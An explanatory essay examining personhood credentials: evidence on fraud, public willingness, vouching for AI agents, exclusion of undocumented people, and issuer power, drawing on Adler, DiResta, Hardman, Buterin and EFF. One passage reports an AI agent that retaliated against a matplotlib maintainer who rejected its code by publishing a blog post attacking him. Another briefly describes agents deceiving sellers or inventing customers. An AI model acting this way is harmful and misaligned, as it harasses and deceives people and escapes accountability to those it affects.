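The Zoom badge signals that the people on a call are human and that they are who they claim to be, which the app checks by comparing the phone's camera image with the record from the iris scan. The personhood credential that Adler and colleagues propose deliberately leaves out the identity check. DiResta describes an employee of the engineering company Arup who wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues. The criminals were real people, so each could have held a valid personhood credential.

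Tinder is a closer match for the proposal because fake dating profiles are one of the paper's examples. But a list of partners does not show that fraud has fallen. Roberts reports that advocates consider World's system effective, without giving figures for fraud before and after a company adopted it.

It is hard to tell whether credentials would reduce fake accounts, partly because platforms have no agreed way to count them. Adler and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and asked governments and companies to develop a method. Online survey platforms would be a good place to start, since researchers already have tests that catch most AI respondents. Researchers could run the same tests before and after a platform introduces credentials, and compare the failure rates with those on a platform that makes no change.

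### Whether people would use them

Credentials also need people who are willing to hold them. Ide and Sharma (2025), of Pennsylvania State University, studied that willingness in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*. They first reviewed existing systems, including World, BrightID and several national ID schemes, using documentation, app reviews and their own attempts to sign up. They then interviewed 23 people online and asked them to think aloud while sketching how a credential should work.

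Many participants were wary of the "unknown risk" of a new technology compared with the checks they already knew. Their willingness to use a credential depended on what data the issuer wanted, whether the issuer was a government or a company, and what the credential was for. Some thought credentials could make online activities fairer, for instance games and paid surveys, where fake users take opportunities from real ones. Participants often considered face recognition more resilient than fingerprints.

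Participants suggested credentials that expire, periodic biometric checks and government supervision of issuers. Regular face checks would make renting out a credential less convenient, because the holder would have to be available for each one. But they would also require people to hand over biometric data more often, and an organized group of willing holders could still pass them. Interviews with 23 people can reveal such concerns but not how common they are.

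The best available figures on whether people would use the credentials come from a survey that DiResta conducted with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November 2025. Over 75% of the people surveyed were willing to use a credential in finance or medicine, but only about 25% were willing to use one for social media. DiResta gives these results ahead of the full survey, without the sample size or the wording of the questions, so the exact percentages are provisional.

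The gap is still large enough to matter, and it is on social media, where sockpuppets do much of their damage and anonymity is most useful. Banks and hospitals usually need to know who their customers are, so an anonymous credential adds little there.

Low uptake would also make it hard to infer much about accounts without credentials. Consider a hypothetical site with 900,000 real accounts and 100,000 fake ones, where credentials are optional and no fake account has one. If a quarter of the real users verify themselves, the share of fakes among the unverified accounts rises only from 10% to about 13%. If three-quarters do, it rises to about 31%. Even then, a site that hid all unverified accounts would hide more than two real accounts for every fake one.

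People may not act as they say they will in a survey. If a popular site required the credential, many of the reluctant 75% would probably get one because they would have little choice, and that would solve the uptake problem.

### Vouching for AI agents

Bots no longer have to pretend to be human to deceive people. An agent can admit that it is an AI and still claim to represent a customer who doesn't exist, or one buyer can send ten agents to an auction with low offers to make the seller doubt an item's value. Adler and colleagues suggest that agents could prove they act for a credential holder, and that a site could see when several agents act for the same holder. Companies have begun to sell something similar. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new tools for banks include agent verification.

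The authors think the credentials could work even if they were voluntary. They borrow an argument from economics that if honest people can easily prove they are honest, most will, and others will start to distrust anyone who doesn't. But the argument depends on nearly all honest users having a credential. If only a quarter of them do, an agent without one most likely belongs to someone who never signed up.

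An incident in 2026 shows what a credential would and would not add. DiResta recounts how an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular open-source project for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent, which had found his personal website, then published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping, commented on his other work and called him insecure. The person who ran the agent was hard to trace. Shambaugh wrote that in theory whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it, but that in practice "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible".

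If the site that hosts matplotlib's code had required every agent to have a credential holder behind it, Shambaugh would have known that some real person had vouched for Rathbun. The site could have suspended that person's credential, along with any other agents they ran there, and the person could not simply have launched a replacement under a new name. The risk of suspension might also have made the person supervise the agent more carefully.

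Shambaugh still would not have known who the operator was, so he could not have asked them to take the post down or sued them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that proposals to hold people legally liable for their agents require an identifiable person, which the credential alone does not provide. A ban might not have affected the blog post either. If another company hosted the blog, the operator would have had a different pseudonym there, with nothing to connect the two.

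A credential also doesn't show that anyone is supervising an agent. A person can vouch for one and not look at it again for a week. On sites that ban agents, such as a dating app that wants its members to write their own messages, someone can verify themselves honestly at sign-up and then hand the account to an AI. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as round-the-clock activity, but then the site is again relying on behavioural filters.

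The authors expected that a fuller system for verifying agents and the people behind them would be necessary. In her essay, DiResta writes that such a system should establish that the agent is automated, whom it acts for, and that it has that person's permission for a particular task, which the person can withdraw. She still wants people to reveal as little as possible in ordinary use. But someone in Shambaugh's position could get a remedy only if somebody could find the operator's name after serious harm, and a personhood credential doesn't let anyone do that.

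## Who would be excluded, and who would control access

People can manage without a personhood credential if few sites ask for one. As more sites ask, the benefits that Adler and colleagues describe grow, but so does the harm to anyone who cannot get a credential or has reason not to show it.

### People who cannot get a credential

Around 850 million people, roughly one in ten worldwide, have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. If issuers relied mainly on government documents, none of these people could enrol. The paper also cites a figure of 3.3 billion people without an official digital identity that they can use for online transactions. Adler and colleagues see this partly as an opportunity, because a personhood credential might be easier to get than an official digital identity.

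According to the 2024 personhood credentials proposal, refugees are likely to have particular trouble getting and keeping a credential. A credential should therefore remain valid if its holder changes citizenship or residence, and the proposal suggests that the United Nations programmes that already study refugees' documents could look into this.

Even people who have documents can't always use them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, points out that licences expire, addresses change and some people hold a temporary ID while they wait for a permanent one. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a design based on the digital identity wallets of European Union states, acknowledges that it would exclude residents of other countries and anyone without a personal device to run the wallet. Further development would not remove either limit.

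Biometric systems can enrol people without papers, but they exclude people who have no eyes or hands to scan, and manual labour can wear away fingerprints, as DiResta notes. In India, failed checks in the national ID system, Aadhaar, have reportedly prevented eligible people who had already enrolled from collecting food rations and welfare benefits. A personhood credential that requires regular biometric checks would create the same risk at every check. Vouching needs neither papers nor a scanner, but it works badly for newcomers, dissidents and people who know few others.

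The 2024 proposal calls for optional credentials, a choice of issuers, and a fallback that is not too burdensome for anyone who loses access. A choice of issuers would help a factory worker with worn fingerprints, who could probably use an ID card instead. It would do less for a refugee who has no passport, lives far from an iris scanner and knows nobody with a credential. Displacement can cause all three problems at once. Commercial issuers may not fill the gap either. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported that Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, planned to shrink its presence in most of its markets.

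### Whether a credential can stay optional

Adler and colleagues recommend using credentials to unlock extra features while keeping the basic service open to everyone, which makes exclusion less harmful. But they accept that readers might still discount what unverified people write, or dismiss it as disinformation. Some of the uses they propose would encourage this, such as showing verified accounts to more people or letting users hide unverified ones. Unverified people could still post, but fewer people would see their posts.

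The authors argue that people may come to distrust all strangers online as AI gets harder to recognise, and that a credential could lead readers to believe someone they would otherwise ignore. This benefits only people who can get a credential. The authors also warn that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials or by keeping an issuer's scanners out of the country.

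Christopher Allen (2024), a digital identity specialist, described a related problem, the "Clark Kent" risk, on the World Wide Web Consortium's mailing list. If someone asks Clark Kent, Superman's alter ego, to show whether he belongs to a group of superheroes, refusing makes him look suspicious, even though he has an honest reason for secrecy.

Adler and colleagues rely on the same effect in their argument about unverified AI agents. With people, it would cast suspicion on anyone who avoids credentials out of principle or fear. That suspicion would grow as more people got credentials, so the pressure to get one would be greatest where credentials worked best at separating people from bots.

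Allen also described the "Boundary Breaker", a type of attacker that he and others had outlined in 2021. This person values a system but considers its membership rules unfair and sees no legitimate way to change them, so they try to subvert them. Exclusion is therefore a security problem as well as an injustice. People whom every issuer has turned away would be likely to rent credentials, though many of them would not want to deceive anyone.

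### Hardman's objections

Daniel Hardman, who works on digital credentials, replied on the same mailing list a day later. He thought the proposal promising but objected that it confuses being a person with having an identity. He described identity as sameness, written x = x, and personhood as membership of a set, written x ∈ {humans}. He imagined someone who changes gender and name, is disfigured in an accident, crosses a border without papers and later develops Alzheimer's disease. Any of these events could make it hard to show that they are the same person as before, but they would still be human, as would a criminal with a hundred fake passports.

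To enforce the limit on credentials per person, an issuer has to know whether an applicant has enrolled before. Recognizing the same person again requires a minimal form of identity, so Hardman is right that the credential includes one. He suggested calling it a "human identity credential". This requirement also helps explain who gets excluded, since an issuer may be certain that a refugee is human but unable to tell whether she has already enrolled.

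However, removing identity altogether would defeat much of the proposal's purpose. Hardman wants a personhood credential to support the right to be treated as a human being, and for that it doesn't matter how many credentials someone has. But a forum trying to stop one person from running a thousand accounts needs a limit on credentials per person.

Hardman also objects that the paper makes institutions the judges of personhood. It allows for people vouching for each other, but still assumes that the issuer is an organisation that enrols them. Hardman would have people issue credentials to one another whenever they meet. For example, if two passengers sat together on a plane, their phones would exchange credentials recording that each had met a person. Colleagues or members of an orchestra could issue stronger credentials, based on years of acquaintance. Everyone would collect thousands.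 To check a stranger, software would look for an issuer whom the checker has reason to trust, directly or through a chain of acquaintances. It would then weigh how many such links it found and how close the meetings were, and give less weight to known liars.

Hardman concedes that developers have built almost nothing that lets ordinary people issue credentials, and that trust based on such credentials is "fuzzy, not crisp". If someone you don't know claims to have met someone else you don't know, you have little reason to believe it. The scheme also can't stop one person from posing as several, since a swindler could carry ten phones on the underground and collect credentials for ten supposed people. A phone that records every meeting could also reveal a great deal about its owner's life, unless the design hid that record very carefully.

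As a compromise, Hardman suggests that a government could write the rules and train its employees, who would then issue credentials in their own names, making a particular person answerable for each decision. The government would certify only what it knows, such as that an employee had completed the training. But it would still choose whom to train and what the rules say, so it would keep most of the control that Hardman wants to take from institutions.

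### One identity per person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve many of digital ID's privacy problems. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he argues that most of the remaining risks come from trying to give each person exactly one identity, whether the issuer checks passports or irises.

Personhood credentials could make it harder to keep a pseudonym. An ordinary person today can open about five Google accounts, and many people keep one social media account under their own name and another they don't want linked to it. Unlinkable pseudonymity would keep Alice's forum account separate from her marketplace account, but it wouldn't give her two accounts on the forum. A forum could allow several, like the site in the paper's example that allows three. Buterin expects most companies to allow only one,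 because they tend to choose whatever suits their business. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should sometimes have a right to several verified accounts.

Cryptographers have since worked on this problem. *Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which members of a community can post under as many unlinkable personas as they like. The service can still restrict someone who breaks the rules, without learning who they are. Alice could then have her second account if the forum adopted the system.

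Coercion is harder to prevent. Anyone who forces Alice to hand over her private key can compute all her nullifiers and, with the services' records, find every account she has verified. With ordinary accounts, she could admit to one and keep quiet about the rest. Buterin notes that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could make similar demands. One defence is for Alice and the service to compute her pseudonym jointly, so that she can't reveal it without the service's help. But the service must then stay online and refuse to help whoever is coercing her.

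Allowing everyone a fixed number of identities doesn't prevent coercion, because a coercer who knows that each person has five can demand all five. People are safer if nobody can guess how many they have. Adler and colleagues' preferred design would have the same problem if there were three issuers and nearly everyone enrolled with all of them, because a coercer would know to ask for three keys.

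Buterin also considers charging for accounts instead of checking identity, but rejects this as a general solution because it gives rich people and organisations too much influence. Suppose one user has ten times the resources of another and buys ten times as many votes. The richer user also has ten times as much at stake, so each vote is worth ten times as much to them, and the votes together bring a hundred times the benefit. Buterin reasons that if N identities give a person N² times the power, they should cost N² in total.

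If the total price in dollars were, for example, the square of the number of identities, five would cost $25 and 10,000 would cost $100 million. An ordinary person could afford a few pseudonyms, but a bot operator could not afford thousands. However, the operator could pay 2,000 people to get five identities each, and the fees would total $50,000. The formula works only if the system can tell which identities belong to the same person, which unlinkable pseudonyms are designed to prevent.

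Buterin accepts that this ideal is hard to achieve. As the best practical approximation, he recommends many kinds of ID, with no dominant issuer. Most people can get some of them, and each extra one takes more effort. This is close to the paper's design with several issuers, but Buterin adds the condition that no single kind of ID should approach a 100% market share, because sites could then require it and ignore the others. He considers this the biggest risk of systems that try to enrol the whole world.

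### How uses could expand

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the credentials would probably work but would "almost certainly" be abused. He called it a tiny leap from verifying that someone is a person to verifying that they are an adult, and from there to checking their citizenship or political party membership.

Extending credentials from personhood to other facts is technically a small step, because anonymous credentials can carry any statement that an issuer has checked. Lawmakers, though, have started with adulthood. By August 2026, about half of US states had some law requiring age checks online, and EU states were moving towards a common app for them, according to EFF. Once people have a wallet for proving their age, a site could request proof of personhood through the same wallet. Credentials would then expand from age to personhood, the reverse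 of what Downes predicted.

DiResta cites the US Social Security number as a historical precedent. The government introduced it in 1936 to record Social Security payments, and the paper card carried a notice that nobody should use it for identification. In 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in new systems for identifying people. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and from 1970 the law required banks to collect it. Private companies used it too because nearly everyone had one, and it became a national identifier although nobody had designed it as one. India's Aadhaar changed in a similar way, from a unique number to a biometric system central to benefits, banking and insurance.

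Organisations could use the Social Security number to match their records because each person gave the same number to all of them. A well-designed personhood credential gives each service a different nullifier, so it could not become a shared identifier in the same way. More and more services could still demand the credential, however, and that alone would exclude people who don't have one.

Courts can reverse some of this expansion. Adler and colleagues cite an Indian Supreme Court ruling that banks may not require Aadhaar details to open an account. They ask whether similar rules should apply to government-issued personhood credentials in places where services may not demand government ID. Such a rule would legally require services to keep the credentials optional, which a recommendation to companies does not.

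### The power of issuers

Whoever issues a credential that people need can also refuse to issue it. In the system described in *Clear Human Web*, each person's wallet regularly receives new anonymous tokens, and the state could cut off the supply by revoking the person's ID. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that no planned improvement would remove this power. The tokens also reveal which issuer they came from, so a website could learn which country issued the person's ID.

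EFF warns of the same danger in its criticism of zero-knowledge age checks, which doesn't mention personhood credentials. It says an authoritarian government could press an issuer to cut someone off from a service, and argues that issuers could track each use of a credential. The Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body, replies that tracking depends on the implementation. In a "double-blind" system, the issuer doesn't know which site someone is visiting and the site doesn't know who they are.

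The association is right about the cryptography, and personhood credentials must by definition meet the same standard. But users have to trust that the software they receive meets it. EFF reports that the zero-knowledge proofs promised for the EU's age-check app worked only in a demonstration version that most people could not get. A researcher also got the app to accept the same proof of age repeatedly. Better software could fix both problems, but it would not stop an issuer from refusing someone a credential.

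People may not resist the concentration of power over credentials. Some participants in Ide and Sharma's interviews preferred a single issuer as one clear point of trust, and one of them suggested the government. Others wanted several issuers, so that each could flag misuse by another. One participant who favoured several issuers imagined them all holding the same synchronised information. That would put more copies of people's data at risk, whereas Adler and colleagues want each issuer to hold as little data as possible.

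DiResta still supports the idea she helped propose, but she warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access to economic and civic life. Private issuers have a commercial reason to want more places to require their credentials. For example, Tools for Humanity is introducing fees for apps that verify their users through World, according to Biometric Update. Individuals will still pay nothing.

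World also raises the question of the authors' own interests. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, which employed two of the paper's three lead authors, and he co-founded Tools for Humanity. OpenAI's products add to the problem that World sells a solution to. In their acknowledgements, Adler and colleagues thank Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity for contributing to the ideas and explaining proof-of-personhood systems. They also disclose Altman's two roles there and state that the paper endorses no particular system. The design partly supports this, since it requires neither biometrics nor a blockchain and favours several issuers over one. Still, World was already the largest such project, so it stood to gain from any general case for proving personhood.

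Some of World's early customers have financial ties to it. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World's first partners for Zoom calls include Pantera Capital, which had bought World's token, and Bain Capital, whose cryptocurrency arm had also bought it. Their adoption is therefore weaker evidence of demand than adoption by customers without such ties. World also offers to put its scanners in clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a scan their employer wants.

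Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and the Philippines have banned or halted World, according to the newsletter *One Human, Once*. The newsletter also reports that Kenya's High Court ordered the destruction of data from more than 300,000 people in May 2025, and that Bavaria's data protection authority forced World to delete German records. In Chile, a dispute concerned minors' biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks*. Authorities have since lifted some of the earlier restrictions, as Adler and colleagues noted.

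These actions mostly concern how World collects and stores biometric data, so they don't count against credentials based on passports. But they show that a private issuer can lose permission to operate in a whole country, and anyone there who depended on it would then need another issuer. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, also raises the concern that whoever controls the iris scanners could track people across borders. Zero-knowledge proofs don't address this because they protect people when they use a credential, not when they are scanned.

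### DiResta's safeguards

DiResta proposes that a service should ask for the least revealing proof that meets its need. The organizers of a public consultation may need to know that each participant is a different person, but they rarely need names. Banks and hospitals can ask for more. Much of the internet should stay open to anonymous or unverified people.

No document, biometric, device maker or network of acquaintances should be the only way to be recognized as a person. Issuers should use open standards, offer alternatives to people who fail a check, and make it reasonably easy to appeal a decision or recover a lost credential. DiResta also wants the public to understand these systems before they become part of everyday life, because otherwise the companies that build them will make the decisions alone.

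She points to two existing digital ID systems as partial models. Utah's is designed around the user's consent to each disclosure, and the American Civil Liberties Union has praised it. In Estonia, mandatory logs let citizens see who has looked at their data and when. A personhood issuer could keep such a log for its enrolment records, but not for visits to websites, because a central record of those would destroy the privacy the credential is supposed to protect.

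Most of these safeguards depend on issuers and websites limiting what they ask for, even when they would gain by asking for more. DiResta expects private companies to have considerable freedom at first in what they require, and she says they should commit to invading privacy as little as possible. The history of the Social Security number suggests that such commitments will not last unless the law enforces them. EFF's *Digital ID Isn't for Everybody, and That's Okay* says digital ID is as likely to block claims for public assistance as to help with them, and it calls on lawmakers to guarantee better access for people with or without a digital ID. For personhood credentials, that would mean a legal right to reach essential services without one.
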